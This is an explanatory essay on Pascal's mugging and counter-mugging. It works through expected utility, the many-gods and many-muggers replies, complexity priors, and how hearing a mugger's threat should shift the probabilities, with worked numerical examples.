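# Pascal's mugging and counter-mugging: how evidence that a mugger exists bears on tiny probabilities of huge payoffs

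## The mugger's offer and the concepts needed to weigh it

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how to choose when you do not know what your choice will lead to. A stranger asks you for a small sum and says that something enormous, though finite, depends on your answer. You hardly believe him, but under the standard theory of rational choice, a large enough stake makes up for any doubt short of certainty that he is wrong, so you seem bound to pay. Most people who hear the case think that paying would be foolish, but it is hard to say where the reasoning goes wrong, if it does.

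One common reply is that someone could just as well exist who would do the same terrible thing if you *did* pay. This reversed threat is called counter-mugging, and if the two possibilities are equally probable, they cancel. An objection is that you have met only the mugger. Whether that meeting is evidence for the mugger's threat, and whether it is strong enough to justify paying, depends on the details of the offer and on a few concepts from probability theory.

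### A threat and a promise

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007) named the problem. In it, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to run a program that simulates and kills 3^^^^3 people if he doesn't get it. The Matrix is the simulated world in the film of that name, so the stranger is claiming that our world is a computer simulation, that he can contact whoever runs it, and that the computers outside it can simulate any finite number of people.

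The stranger's number, 3^^^^3, is written in Donald Knuth's up-arrow notation, here typed with carets. Each operation repeats the one before it, much as multiplication repeats addition. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3^3 = 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. Two arrows stack the exponents into a tower, worked out from the top down, so 3^^3 = 3^(3^3) = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987, or about 7.6 trillion. Adding one more 3 to that tower gives 3^^4, which already has some 3.6 trillion digits. Three arrows repeat the two-arrow operation, so 3^^^3 = 3^^(3^^3), a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes. The known universe has only about 10^80 atoms, far too few to write that number out with. The fourth arrow in the stranger's threat repeats the three-arrow operation in turn. The important point is that anyone can name the resulting number in six keystrokes, though it is too large to picture.

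Nick Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, replaced the threat with a promise. In his dialogue, a mugger who has forgotten his gun stops Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician, and tries to talk him into handing over his wallet, which holds 10 livres. The mugger offers to bring back 100 livres the next day. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep his word at perhaps 1 in 1,000, so he values the offer at a tenth of a livre and declines. The mugger then raises the offer to 20,000 livres. At 1 in 1,000, that would be worth 20 livres, twice what is in the wallet. But Pascal replies that the chance is now lower, because he doubts that the man even has that much money.

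That is a good answer, and the rest of the dialogue is the mugger's way round it. He now claims to be an Operator of the Seventh Dimension who can supply any finite amount of happiness, and he asks for a probability *before* he names a figure. How likely is it that he has such powers? One in a quadrillion, says Pascal (a quadrillion is 10^15). And that he has them and will also keep any promise he makes tonight, however extravagant? One in 10 quadrillion. Only then does the mugger turn to the sums. Let the wallet be worth one happy day, or 1 unit. A promise of 10 quadrillion happy days merely breaks even:

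(10 quadrillion × 1/10 quadrillion) − 1 = 0

So he feels generous and promises 1,000 quadrillion:

(1,000 quadrillion × 1/10 quadrillion) − 1 = 100 − 1 = 99

Pascal sees no flaw in the mathematics and hands over his wallet.

The order of the questions matters because Pascal has already committed himself to one probability for every promise. He therefore cannot lower it when the promise grows a hundredfold, as he did with the 20,000 livres. Kaczmarek, in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, retells the story with a man who offers to save a quadrillion lives by magic. He notes that his version leaves out this commitment, so the reader is free to let the probability depend on the size of the claim.

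Some notation will serve for both stories. The stake, V, is the size of the gain or loss that the mugger ties to your answer. The cost, c, is what you lose by paying: 5 units for five dollars, at one unit to the dollar. The mugger's claim, M, is the hypothesis that a being with the stated power exists and will cause the loss V only if you refuse. (For a promise, read the loss as the happy days you miss.)

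### Expected utility

Utility is a number for how much an outcome is worth to the person choosing. To get the expected utility of an act, you multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results. According to expected utility theory, a rational agent picks the act with the highest total. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, illustrate this with a coin toss that pays you $10 on heads and costs you $1 on tails. If you value every dollar equally, taking the bet is worth (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × −1) = 4.5, and declining is worth 0, so you should take it. People make a rough version of this calculation when they buy car insurance or carry an umbrella in case it rains.

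Maximizing expected value becomes harder to accept as the probabilities shrink. Kosonen, in *Expected Value Fanaticism*, compares a charity that saves one person for certain with another that has a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The second saves 10 people in expectation, so an expected utility maximizer gives to it, even though it has a 99% chance of saving nobody. A 0.1% chance of saving 10,000 people also saves 10 in expectation, as does a 10^−26 chance of saving 10^27, but many people who would accept the 1% charity balk at the last one.

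Pascal's mugging is a calculation of this kind. Write p for your probability that M is true, and suppose for the moment that M is the only possibility in which anything large happens. Then refusing has an expected utility of −pV and paying has one of −c, so paying comes out ahead whenever

pV > c, that is, whenever V > c/p.

If you give the stranger one chance in 10^20 of telling the truth, paying has the higher expected value whenever the stake is above 5 × 10^20 units. 3^^^^3 lives exceed that even if you value a life at a single dollar. Lowering the probability does not help much. Yudkowsky suggests a decimal point, then as many zeros as the Bible is long, then a 1. Multiplying 3^^^^3 by that fraction still gives roughly 3^^^^3.

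All this assumes that the agent's utility is unbounded, meaning that it has no upper or lower limit, so for any number, some stake is worth more. Bostrom's Pascal explicitly counts 2,000 happy days as exactly twice as good as 1,000, and he makes no allowance for risk or delay. By contrast, a holidaymaker who enjoys each day half as much as the day before has bounded utility. If her first day is worth 1 unit, the whole holiday is worth less than 2 units however long it lasts.

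The enjoyment a person gets from each extra dollar can keep shrinking without her total enjoyment having a ceiling. If she gains one unit of enjoyment each time her savings double, for example, her total can grow past any limit. Hájek and Jackson explain that a scale is "unbounded", rather than "infinite", when no finite number caps it, so every outcome on it can still have a finite value.

### Prior, posterior and likelihood ratio

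The p in these sums is a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and credences ought to move with the evidence. Suppose you go to bed thinking that there is a 20% chance of rain overnight. That is your prior, the probability of the hypothesis before you take a given piece of evidence into account. In the morning the pavement is wet. Rain would make a wet pavement very likely, say 90%. Without rain a street-cleaning cart might still have come by, say 10%. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another, here 90% to 10%, or 9. Bayes' rule combines the two:

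posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying by 9 gives odds of 9 to 4, or about 69%. This is the posterior, the probability after accounting for the evidence.

Two consequences of the rule matter for the mugger's offer. First, surprising evidence can leave the odds unchanged. A man dressed as a clown on that pavement would surprise you, but if he is as likely to turn up after a dry night as after a wet one, the likelihood ratio is 1 and you have learned nothing about the rain. Second, a prior of exactly zero stays at zero whatever you observe, because zero times anything is zero.

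When Bostrom's mugger says that his word must count at least a little as evidence that he has magical powers, he is in effect claiming a likelihood ratio above 1. A likelihood ratio compares two hypotheses, but he does not say which rival hypothesis he has in mind.

### Why the finite stakes matter

Pascal's own wager is an argument for believing in God, or at least for taking steps to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* sets it out in three premises. The first is that wagering for God brings infinite utility if God exists, while every other outcome has finite utility. The second is that your probability for God's existence should be positive, and the third is that you should maximize expected utility. Infinity times any positive number is infinity, so wagering for God has the highest expected utility however small that positive probability is.

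Infinite payoffs raise a separate problem, which Hájek and Jackson illustrate with someone who tosses a coin to decide whether to wager for God. Half of infinity is still infinity, so by Pascal's reckoning the coin-tosser has the same expected payoff as the believer, and so does someone who lets a million-ticket lottery decide. A critic can blame this absurd result on the infinite values and keep ordinary decision theory.

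That way out doesn't work against the mugger, because Bostrom has him insist that his powers are strictly finite. With finite sums, the coin-tosser's problem goes away, because tossing a coin over the wallet has an expected surplus of 49.5, half of the 99 for simply handing it over. Making the reward finite also reduces the wager's reach very little. Hájek and Jackson point out that any real audience is finite, so among the members who give God a positive probability, one gives the lowest. A finite reward large enough for that person is large enough for the others.

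Finite stakes also make it harder to argue that opposed possibilities cancel. The usual answer to Pascal's wager is that for every god who rewards belief, you can imagine another who punishes it. Yudkowsky remarks that cancelling is easy to argue for when all the prospects are infinite, since infinities are "featureless and blank" and all look the same size. With a huge but finite stake, the probabilities have to match, and even a tiny mismatch leaves a huge difference in expected value.

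Counterfactual mugging, listed on the discussion site LessWrong, is a separate puzzle despite its name. A perfect predictor tosses a coin and asks you for $100 if it lands tails. On heads, it pays you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid on tails.

### An agent that cannot laugh

Yudkowsky was worried about artificial intelligence. He imagined a machine that calculates the prior probability of each hypothesis from the length of its shortest description, so that a gigantic stake lowers the probability only a little if a short formula can name it. A human being who meets the stranger dismisses him as a philosopher trying to make quick money. The machine has no common sense outside its program with which to reject the result, so it acts on whatever the program computes. If somebody tried the mugging on it as a joke, a tiny probability of affecting 3^^^^3 lives would outweigh the fate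 of the actual Earth.

He said this happens only if the probabilities of the various scenarios do not exactly cancel. When they don't cancel, the machine's choice depends entirely on tiny differences between tiny probabilities. This condition is important because counter-mugging is an attempt to show that it fails.

Yudkowsky thought the machine would be wrong to pay. He wrote that he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than give up the five dollars on such grounds. But he could not say what standard he was using to judge the answer wrong. Perhaps it was an instinct against arguments that anyone could use to exploit him, or a habit of ignoring very small probabilities. He published the problem because he had no satisfactory solution. Kaczmarek reads Bostrom's dialogue as a reduction to absurdity of standard expected value theory, based on the theory's commitment to fanaticism,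 the view that any chance of a good, however tiny, can beat a guaranteed modest good if the possible payoff is large enough.

### What the argument for paying assumes

Neither author lists his premises. Written out, the case for paying takes six.

1. Maximization: you should choose the act with the highest expected utility, however small the probabilities that go into it.
2. Unbounded utility: for any number you pick, some finite stake is worth more.
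3. Open-mindedness: your probability for the mugger's claim is greater than zero.
4. Slow decline: as the mugger raises the stake, the probability of his claim does not fall so fast that pV stays below c.
5. No offset: the chance that *paying* brings on an equally vast loss is smaller than the chance that refusing does, and by enough that the difference, multiplied by V, still exceeds c.
6. Defined sums: once every possible outcome has gone into them, the expected utilities of paying and of refusing are still definite numbers that you can compare.

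Open-mindedness looks the hardest to give up. It follows from regularity, the principle that only impossibilities get probability zero. Regularity has its critics. Hájek and Jackson give the example of a radium atom decaying at exactly noon. This is possible, but the standard mathematics gives it probability zero. A stranger with strange powers is not much like a single point on a continuous scale, though, and giving his powers probability zero would commit you to disbelieving him whatever he did in front of you.

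Bostrom's Pascal concedes the first four premises. Before the mugger mentions magic, Pascal is already committed to maximizing expected utility on an unbounded scale. When asked whether the mugger's story might be true, he gives the mugger's powers a very low but nonzero probability. He grants slow decline by giving the same probability for every possible promise. Neither of them raises the last two premises. The mugger's calculation includes only two outcomes, that he delivers or that Pascal loses his wallet, and Pascal never asks what else might happen if he pays.

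## Listing the possibilities: the mugger's claim and its reverse

In *Re: Pascal's Mugging*, Johnson argues that the two outcomes Pascal considers in Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* are a false dichotomy. Pascal takes the mugger's promise of happy days seriously only because almost anything is possible, but then it is also possible that he will hand over his wallet and suffer 1,000 quadrillion miserable days. Johnson sees no evidence for either the happy or the miserable days, so he gives them equal probabilities, which eliminates the expected gain from handing over the wallet.

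Yudkowsky's version has the same gap. In the comments beneath his *Pascal's Mugging*, a reader named Andrew pointed out that the stranger might kill the people even if he gets his five dollars, or spare them even if he doesn't. "He is telling the truth" and "he is lying" therefore don't cover the ground, because there are several things he could be lying about. What matters for your decision is how the loss V depends on your answer, and there are four ways it can:

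- V follows only if you refuse, as the mugger says.
- V follows only if you pay.
- V follows whatever you do.
- V doesn't follow whatever you do.

Nearly all of your probability goes to the last possibility, in which a man with no powers wants five dollars. But if your answer has no effect on V, it only determines who ends up with the money. The case for paying therefore depends on whether V is more likely to follow if you refuse than if you pay.

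### The decision table

The simplest way for V to follow from paying is an unseen counter-mugger, K. This is a merely imagined being who would cause the loss V if you paid, and who has said nothing to you. Write m for the probability of the mugger's claim, M, and k for the probability of K. The utilities are then:

| | M is true (probability m) | K is true (probability k) | Neither is true |
|---|---|---|---|
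| Pay | −c | −V − c | −c |
| Refuse | −V | 0 | 0 |

Paying costs you c in every column, plus V if K is true. Refusing costs you V if M is true and nothing otherwise. So the expected utilities are:

paying: −kV − c

refusing: −mV

Subtracting the second from the first gives the net value of paying:

(m − k)V − c

On this reckoning, you should pay only if m − k is greater than c/V. If V will happen whatever you do, you subtract V from both cells in the last column, and the difference between them stays the same. It also makes no difference if both beings exist, because you then lose V either way and the extra terms cancel.

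Take c = 5 and give both hypotheses a prior probability of 10^−30. Suppose the mugger threatens a loss of 10^40 units. If you consider only M, the net value of paying is

10^−30 × 10^40 − 5 = 10^10 − 5,

or just under ten billion units. With K in the table it is

(10^−30 − 10^−30) × 10^40 − 5 = −5.

The value of paying no longer depends on V. Even if the mugger raises his threat to 3^^^^3 lives, paying is still worth −5, because the larger number is multiplied by zero.

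This way of keeping the money is attractive because you can still maximize expected utility on an unbounded scale and give the mugger's claim a positive probability that doesn't fall as he raises the stake. The only assumption you reject in the case for paying is that the chance of harm from paying doesn't offset the chance of harm from refusing. But the result depends on giving M and K the same probability.

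### From many gods to many muggers

The cancelling argument is much older than the mugger and comes from the many-gods objection to Pascal's wager. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this objection as a complaint that Pascal's table has too few columns. His columns are "God exists" and "God does not exist", and he means the Catholic God, so the second column combines atheism with every other god. Denis Diderot remarked in 1746 that an imam could reason the same way just as well. More gods are also easy to invent. In 1966 the philosopher Cargile offered one for every real number x, a god who likes contemplating x above all else.

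Adding rival gods doesn't automatically help someone who would rather not wager at all. Duncan, in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, considers a god who saves only Christians and another who saves only Muslims. Christians and Muslims each have a chance of an infinite reward, but the unbeliever has none. To match them, he needs a god who saves unbelievers and annihilates believers. Duncan credits earlier scholarship with finding this "skeptic-favoring god" in Leslie Stephen's 1898 work. Yudkowsky's version is "Professor God", who lets only atheists into Heaven. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* mention another variant, Martin's "perverse master" of 1983, who punishes people who wager for him and rewards those who don't.

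If the rewards are infinite, any positive probability of a god who favors skeptics gives unbelief an infinite expected utility too. Duncan thinks this makes the objection too easy, for the same reason the coin-tosser's wager looked absurd. With an infinite prize, a lottery ticket that wins 999,999 times in a million has the same expected utility as one that wins once in a million.

His remedy is to replace infinity with H, a finite number as large as you like. Let p<sub>c</sub> be the probability of the Christian-favoring god and p<sub>s</sub> that of the skeptic-favoring one, and let f stand for what Christian belief is expected to cost in this life. Believing then has the higher expected utility if and only if

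p<sub>c</sub> − p<sub>s</sub> > f/H.

This is the same condition as m − k > c/V, with salvation as the stake. Since H is enormous, f/H is practically zero, so the choice depends on which god is more probable. If p<sub>c</sub> is 0.00002 and p<sub>s</sub> is 0.00001, belief has a far higher expected value. So once the stakes are finite, anyone who objects that an opposite god is possible also has to say how probable he is.

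Defenders of the wager have an answer to this that the mugger lacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Jordan, who would dismiss outlandish gods because they have "no backing of tradition". Tradition might favor the god of a large religion over one that a philosopher made up, but an Operator of the Seventh Dimension has no tradition behind him. The mugger can add only that he has appeared and K hasn't.

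In the 2007 comment thread, Tom McCabe applied the cancelling argument to the mugger by asking why withholding five dollars should make deaths more likely rather than less. He wrote that typing QWERTYUIOP might unleash almost endless suffering in the "real world" if we live in a simulation whose overlords have programmed it oddly. He types it anyway, since doing so could just as easily save lives. Another commenter, Mitchell, observed that you can mug yourself with nobody else present by imagining that 3^^^^3 lives depend on some ordinary action. If such possibilities didn't at least roughly cancel, you would have to consider them before every keystroke.

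Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, develop the argument most fully, calling it the "many muggers" response. They continue Bostrom's dialogue until the mugger's associates fill the alley and a stranger appears. The stranger says that if Pascal declines and the mugger walks away dejected, one of the associates might give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss *because* he declined. When the mugger calls this outlandish, Pascal replies that they had agreed not to give possible events a probability of zero.

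Hiller and Hasan argue that the mugger has made one remote possibility "salient", meaning that Pascal now includes it in his calculation. He has left out the equally remote possibilities on the other side. They claim that each remote outcome of paying, not just the mugger's promised reward, has a partner among the remote outcomes of refusing, with the same probability and the same reward, so Pascal can ignore both sets.

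They say that Pascal can't ignore a possibility merely because it is improbable. Driving a petrol car has a slight chance of making the world worse through its emissions and a slight chance of making it better, but the first chance is larger, so the driver has to count it. Pascal likewise has to count the danger that the mugger will knock him out. The chance of a blow in any given quadrillionth of the next few seconds is minute, but stepping back lowers the chance in every one, so nothing offsets the danger. Their argument therefore depends on the possibilities being symmetric in the case of the mugger's promise.

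### What people mean by counter-mugging

Writers use "counter-mugging" loosely, and the things they use it for have different effects on the calculation.

In the arguments so far, the counter-mugger has been unseen. McCabe's keyboard and Johnson's miserable days are examples. The "reversal test" on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, also sets an imagined "anti-mugger" against the mugger. In Hiller and Hasan's alley, Pascal can see the associates, but none of them has offered him anything for refusing the mugger, so the counter-mugger is unseen there too.

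A visible counter-mugger is a second person who actually turns up and threatens you with a loss if you pay the first. You then have testimony on both sides. The counter-mugger also has the advantage of speaking second, which Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, illustrates with what he calls the Very Simple Game. You name a number, then I name a number, and I win if mine is higher. Few people would play if they had to go first. The counter-mugger can likewise make up for being less believable by naming a larger loss. If you think his threat is a thousandth as probable as the mugger's claim, he can name a loss a thousand times as large as the mugger's figure, so that probability times size is the same for both. The mugger can then raise his own figure, and the two can keep raising their figures without limit.

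A tempter, T, is the mugger himself, if he has the power he claims but will do the reverse of what he says. He is the counterpart of Martin's perverse master. Since the tempter causes the loss V if you pay, his probability goes on the same side of the calculation as k, and the net value of paying becomes

(m − k − t)V − c,

where t is the probability of T. How large t is depends on what such a being would want.

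Finally, the victim can answer the mugger with an offer of his own. Baumann's reply to Bostrom ends with a joke in which Pascal offers to keep his wallet today and come back tomorrow with much more money in it. Someone on LessWrong later proposed a similar "counter" solution, and a reader objected that the victim's threat isn't credible. But the mugger's isn't very credible either, which is why the joke works. If the mugger believes his own argument, Pascal can make a promise large enough that the mugger ought to leave without the wallet.

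The counter-offer is a good way to embarrass the mugger, but it doesn't help Pascal decide what to do, because it leaves m, k and V, and therefore his table, unchanged. A mugger who has never cared about expected utility can dismiss it and repeat his demand.

### Do the probabilities have to be equal?

Yudkowsky accepted the cancelling argument against Pascal's original wager, but not against his own problem. When a commenter wrote that the probability of destroying the universe by typing QWERTYUIOP exactly equaled the probability of saving it, he objected that these are different scenarios. An artificial intelligence that calculates its priors isn't trying to make them cancel, so he saw no reason why it should arrive at the same number for both. With 3^^^^3 lives at stake, he wrote, even a difference of 2 to the power of minus a googolplex would decide the matter, where a googolplex is 1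 followed by 10^100 zeros.

A much larger difference is easier to follow. Keep k at 10^−30 and raise m by 0.1%, to 1.001 × 10^−30. Now m − k is 10^−33, so paying has the higher expected utility whenever V is above

5/10^−33 = 5 × 10^33.

With no counter-mugger at all, the threshold was about 5 × 10^30. An unseen counter-mugger who is 99.9% as probable as the mugger has therefore made him multiply his threat by a thousand, which takes him no effort. At his original figure of 10^40, paying is ahead by

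10^−33 × 10^40 − 5 = 9,999,995 units.

To offset a payoff of 3^^^^3, k would have to be so close to m that their difference, multiplied by 3^^^^3, was at most 5.

Andrew didn't think that two huge numbers would cancel exactly, but he objected that Yudkowsky had made up the numbers and then insisted that the difference favor paying, when he might have "got the sign wrong". This is a fair point against the mugger, who needs m to be larger than k but hasn't argued that it is. Yudkowsky answered that a negative difference would be just as bad. If k is 0.1% larger than m, then at a stake of 10^40 an expected utility maximizer would sooner burn ten million dollars than hand over five, so it would refuse the mugger for a reason as strange as the one for paying.

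The best defence of exact equality uses a complexity prior, as Yudkowsky's machine does. In its simplest form, this prior gives a hypothesis whose shortest description takes n binary digits a probability of 2^−n. One commenter who sided with McCabe argued that the reversed hypothesis is exactly as complex as the original. A full description of M would include the computers outside the Matrix, the being who has access to them, the number 3^^^^3, and a rule to kill the people if you refuse. Changing only "refuse" to "pay" gives the reversed hypothesis. The two descriptions have the same length, so they get the same prior without any special rule against muggers.

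The argument can't rest on the swap alone, though, because the prior depends on the *shortest* description of each hypothesis. If the language has a short word for paying and expresses refusing as "not paying", one of the two rules may need an extra digit, which halves its prior. If K needs the extra digit, then k is 5 × 10^−31, m − k is also 5 × 10^−31, and the mugger needs a stake of only 10^31. In a different language, M could need the extra digit instead. You can't be sure of a tie without knowing the shortest description of both hypotheses, and no general procedure finds it.

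One of these beings may also have a description shorter than its written-out rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lycan and Schlesinger argued in 1989, in the debate about Pascal's wager, that an absolutely perfect God is simpler than his rivals, because perfection implies all his other traditional attributes, whereas each rival needs further details. Whether or not they are right about God, they use simplicity to break a tie between hypotheses that a critic had treated as equals. A being who wants money and a being who wants you to keep yours might also differ in simplicity.

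A complexity prior assigns probabilities according to the lengths of hypotheses' descriptions, which can differ without any observation. This answers another commenter, who asked how a computation could arrive at any difference when it starts with no data about how keystrokes affect unobservable lives. The commenter's point would hold for a rule that treats hypotheses as equally probable whenever no evidence separates them, but that rule assumes equality from the start.

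A weaker claim remains, about what people have reason to believe. Hiller and Hasan's stranger admits that some of the remote possibilities may be more likely than others "in some objective sense", but says that Pascal, from his position, has no reason to give one set a greater expected value than the other. He adds that if the totals did differ, maybe Pascal should take the offer. Duncan reaches a similar view about the gods. He thinks that scripture gives the Christian-favoring god a slight advantage, and that the skeptic-favoring god gains one from being less unjust, since he at least rewards people for respecting the evidence. Nobody can compare these advantages precisely enough to detect a difference of 0.001%, so Duncan concludes that the comparison is indeterminate, not that the probabilities are equal.

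The distinction matters when the stake is this large. Suppose all you can say is that m − k lies somewhere between −10^−33 and 10^−33. At a stake of 10^40, the net value of paying then lies somewhere between minus ten million and plus ten million, give or take your five dollars. You can't conclude that paying is worth −5, because you can't tell what it is worth. This may be enough for Pascal to answer the mugger, who said that expected utility *required* him to pay. It doesn't require that if Pascal can't establish whether m or k is larger. But this would not help a machine that assigns an exact probability to every hypothesis, because the machine would find some difference between m and k and act on it.

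Symmetry is most plausible in cases like McCabe's keyboard, where nobody has told him to type the letters or not to. One commenter agreed with him that the keyboard possibilities cancel exactly, but still thought the mugger was a problem because a spoken threat is at least a little evidence.

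## Updating on having met the mugger

If a gunman threatens to shoot you unless you hand over your wallet, you don't keep it just because some other gunman might shoot people who obey. In *Does this solve Pascal's Muggings?*, a commenter uses a similar threat to dispute the reversal test and its imagined anti-mugger. Threats are usually some evidence of what will happen if you refuse, and it would be odd if Pascal's mugger were a complete exception. But Pascal's mugger offers only his word, with nothing like the gun to back it up.

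### What you have actually met

People who answer the counter-mugging argument by saying that you have met the mugger tend to run three propositions together:

- Someone who makes this threat exists.
- He has the power that he claims.
- He will act as he says, so that the loss V follows only if you refuse.

Once the man has spoken, you can be certain that someone makes this threat, but that was already very likely, since anyone can say the words. The mugger's claim, M, is about his power and his conduct. You have observed neither, and have only heard him say that he has powers from outside the Matrix.

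One commenter on *Pascal's Mugging* imagines the stranger painting mile-high letters in the sky as evidence of his power. The commenter points out that you might still have gone insane, or the man might have found a way to paint the sky even though there is no Matrix. The letters also wouldn't show whether he would carry out his threats. A bare threat is much weaker evidence, and how much it should change your belief depends on the likelihood ratio.

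### Bayes' rule in the running example

Before the meeting, M and the unseen counter-mugger, K, each have a probability of 10^−30. Suppose that if M is true, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that you will hear this threat, since a being with such powers might never bother to tell you about them. If M is false, the chance is 1 in a million, because pranksters (and philosophers) sometimes say such things. The likelihood ratio is then

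10^−3 / 10^−6 = 1,000,

and the posterior probability of M is

(10^−30 × 10^−3) / (10^−30 × 10^−3 + (1 − 10^−30) × 10^−6) ≈ 10^−33 / 10^−6 = 10^−27.

The denominator is the total probability of hearing the threat, nearly all of which comes from pranksters. So the odds against M are still a billion billion billion to one after the update, even though M is a thousand times as probable as before.

There is no such increase for K, because the existence of an unseen being who would punish you for paying doesn't make a stranger any more likely to ask you for five dollars. You would hear the threat about one time in a million whether or not K is true, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and k stays near 10^−30.

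A story from the same comment thread illustrates the difference. An unarmed robber demands $10 and claims that his friend, a professional sniper, is watching from a few hundred yards away. You may well doubt him, but you are still slightly more likely to be shot if you refuse. The commenter added that paying would remove only the danger from *his* friend. Other snipers might be elsewhere in town with plans of their own, "about whom you have even less information". K is like one of those other snipers. They may exist, but nothing the robber has said makes that more likely.

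You could even lower k a little, because K might have spoken up and hasn't. If he would have announced himself one time in 1,000, his silence multiplies k by about 0.999. At a stake of 10^30, this changes the expected value by a thousandth of a unit, so you can ignore it.

With the new probabilities, the net value of paying is

(10^−27 − 10^−30)V − 5.

Before the meeting it was −5 whatever the stake. Now paying has the higher expected utility once V exceeds about 5 × 10^27, and at V = 10^30 it is worth

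1,000 − 1 − 5 = 994 units.

It is tempting to put this down to the mugger's power having become more believable, but that alone wouldn't break the tie. The probability that some being ties V to your answer, one way or the other, is roughly m + k. The meeting raises it from 2 × 10^−30 to about 1.001 × 10^−27, a factor of about 500. If m and k had both risen by a factor of 500, they would still cancel. The tie breaks because of what the meeting tells you about the direction of the threat. Suppose that a being of this sort does exist. Before the meeting, there was a 50% chance that he would punish refusal instead of payment, and now there is a 99.9% chance, because the stranger asked for money and didn't warn you against giving it. (A tempter would ask for the money too, so the figure also depends on what such a being would want.)

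The chances of 10^−3 and 10^−6 are only guesses, so the likelihood ratio, L, could have other values. After the meeting, m is about L × 10^−30. If L is above 1, paying has the higher expected value when V is greater than 5 / ((L − 1) × 10^−30).

| Likelihood ratio, L | Stake above which paying has the higher expected utility |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 × 10^27 |
| 2 | 5 × 10^30 |
| 1.001 | 5 × 10^33 |
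| 1.000000001 | 5 × 10^39 |
| 1 or less | none |

If the threat is a thousand times as probable when M is true as when it is false, the mugger needs to name a figure of 5 × 10^27. If it is only a billionth more probable, the figure has to be about 10^12 times larger. This doesn't stop him, because he only has to name the figure, not pay it. A likelihood ratio of 1 or less would stop him.

### Could the threat be no evidence at all?

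McCabe had asked why withholding five dollars should make deaths more likely and not less. Someone replied that the mugger had said so, and that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. This is the simplest reason to think L is above 1, but another commenter immediately objected that the mugger claims not to be a person in the conventional sense. If he is telling the truth, what we know about people may not apply to him. If he isn't, he has opened with an outrageous lie for profit and you can't trust him. The reply was that he would still be a thinking being of some kind. You should expect words and deeds to be connected even in so broad a class, though more loosely than in people.

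Others in the thread beneath *Pascal's Mugging* thought there was no such evidence. Michael Vassar held that a claim and its reverse have equal priors, because they are equally complex, and equal posteriors, because nothing connects the claims with the facts. He was answering a reader who thought the posteriors of rival religions would almost certainly differ, since the world contains too much evidence for them to be equal.

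Another commenter gave a reason to think that the mugger's story is unconnected to whether it is true. If somebody tells you that a man is attacking a woman round the corner, you should go and look, even though you have no more direct proof of this than of the mugger's story, because you have good reason to think that reports of attacks correlate with attacks. Nobody has experience of visitors from outside a simulation, so nobody has grounds for thinking that their reports correlate with anything.

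This is a fair description of our ignorance, but it doesn't justify a likelihood ratio of 1. The clown on the wet pavement had a ratio of 1 because we know enough about clowns to say that their presence doesn't depend on whether it rained overnight. We have no track record for the mugger, so we are unsure what the ratio is, and saying it is exactly 1 is as definite a claim as saying it is 1,000.

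Nick Tarleton, who also took part in 2007, found it very implausible that a threat could be "literally zero Bayesian evidence" that the speaker would carry it out. He did allow that it might be weak enough to take much of the force out of the problem. Yudkowsky replied, "Nothing could possibly be that weak." In the running example, the expected gain from paying, before subtracting the five dollars, is (L − 1) × 10^−30 × V. For that to stay below 5 when V is 3^^^^3, L would have to differ from 1 by less than

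(5 × 10^30) / 3^^^^3.

Any ordinary piece of evidence, even a cough from the next room or a stranger's choice of tie, would be a far better guide to M than a difference that small. Yudkowsky concluded that once his machine sees any evidence, the resulting difference in expected utility overrides every other consideration in its decisions, unless the evidence is weak in proportion to the size of the mugger's number.

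A commenter named Clough answered that the evidence was even weaker, and that anyone willing to consider 3^^^3 units of harm should also consider probabilities like 1 in 4^^^4. Yudkowsky was willing to consider them, but he said his machine couldn't arrive at one because it has to calculate probabilities from the lengths of descriptions and can't just choose a conveniently small number.

There is also a more direct argument that L is above 1, which comes from a commenter called HopeFox. Imagine that Pascal's muggers mob you on your doorstep and fill your mailbox with chain letters, so that in any given minute you have a 0.5 chance of receiving a false threat. Let x be the chance that a genuine threat arrives in that minute. When you do receive a threat, the probability that it is genuine is

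x / (0.5 + x),

which is about 2x if x is tiny. The false threats hide the genuine one, but they don't make it any less likely to have been sent. HopeFox's point is that such threats would be more common in a world where somebody can carry them out than in a world where nobody can.

In the running example, such a flood of prank threats would make the chance of a threat 0.5 if M is false and 0.501 if M is true, a likelihood ratio of 1.002. The mugger would then need a stake of about 2.5 × 10^33, half a million times what he needed when threats were rare. This doesn't settle the matter in your favour, because he can still name a stake that large.

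HopeFox assumes that false threats are equally common whether or not M is true. That is reasonable if M is the claim that a being with the mugger's claimed powers exists somewhere and might speak to you. But if you ask whether *this* stranger is that being, his threat could even be evidence that he isn't, since someone with such powers may be less likely than a swindler to want five dollars.

The wording of the threat is evidence too. One commenter observed that a number like 3^^^^3 is simple enough to appear in a true hypothesis about a torturer, but that its simplicity also makes it a likely choice for a philosopher trying to make easy money. If the stranger names that number and mentions the Matrix, the obvious explanation is that he has read *Pascal's Mugging*. A likelihood ratio of 1,000 in favor of his claim is probably too high. But it would also be surprising if his exact words were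 exactly as likely to come from a reader of the essay as from a being outside the Matrix.

Briggs, in *Pascal's Mugging Is Silly*, agrees that you should update on the meeting, but thinks the update reduces the probability of a payoff to zero. On his view, an event has a probability only given some evidence. If someone on the street offers to double your money tomorrow, your evidence is "This guy is a lunatic", and you deduce that the chance he will pay is 0. If he offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days, you have more evidence that he is a lunatic.

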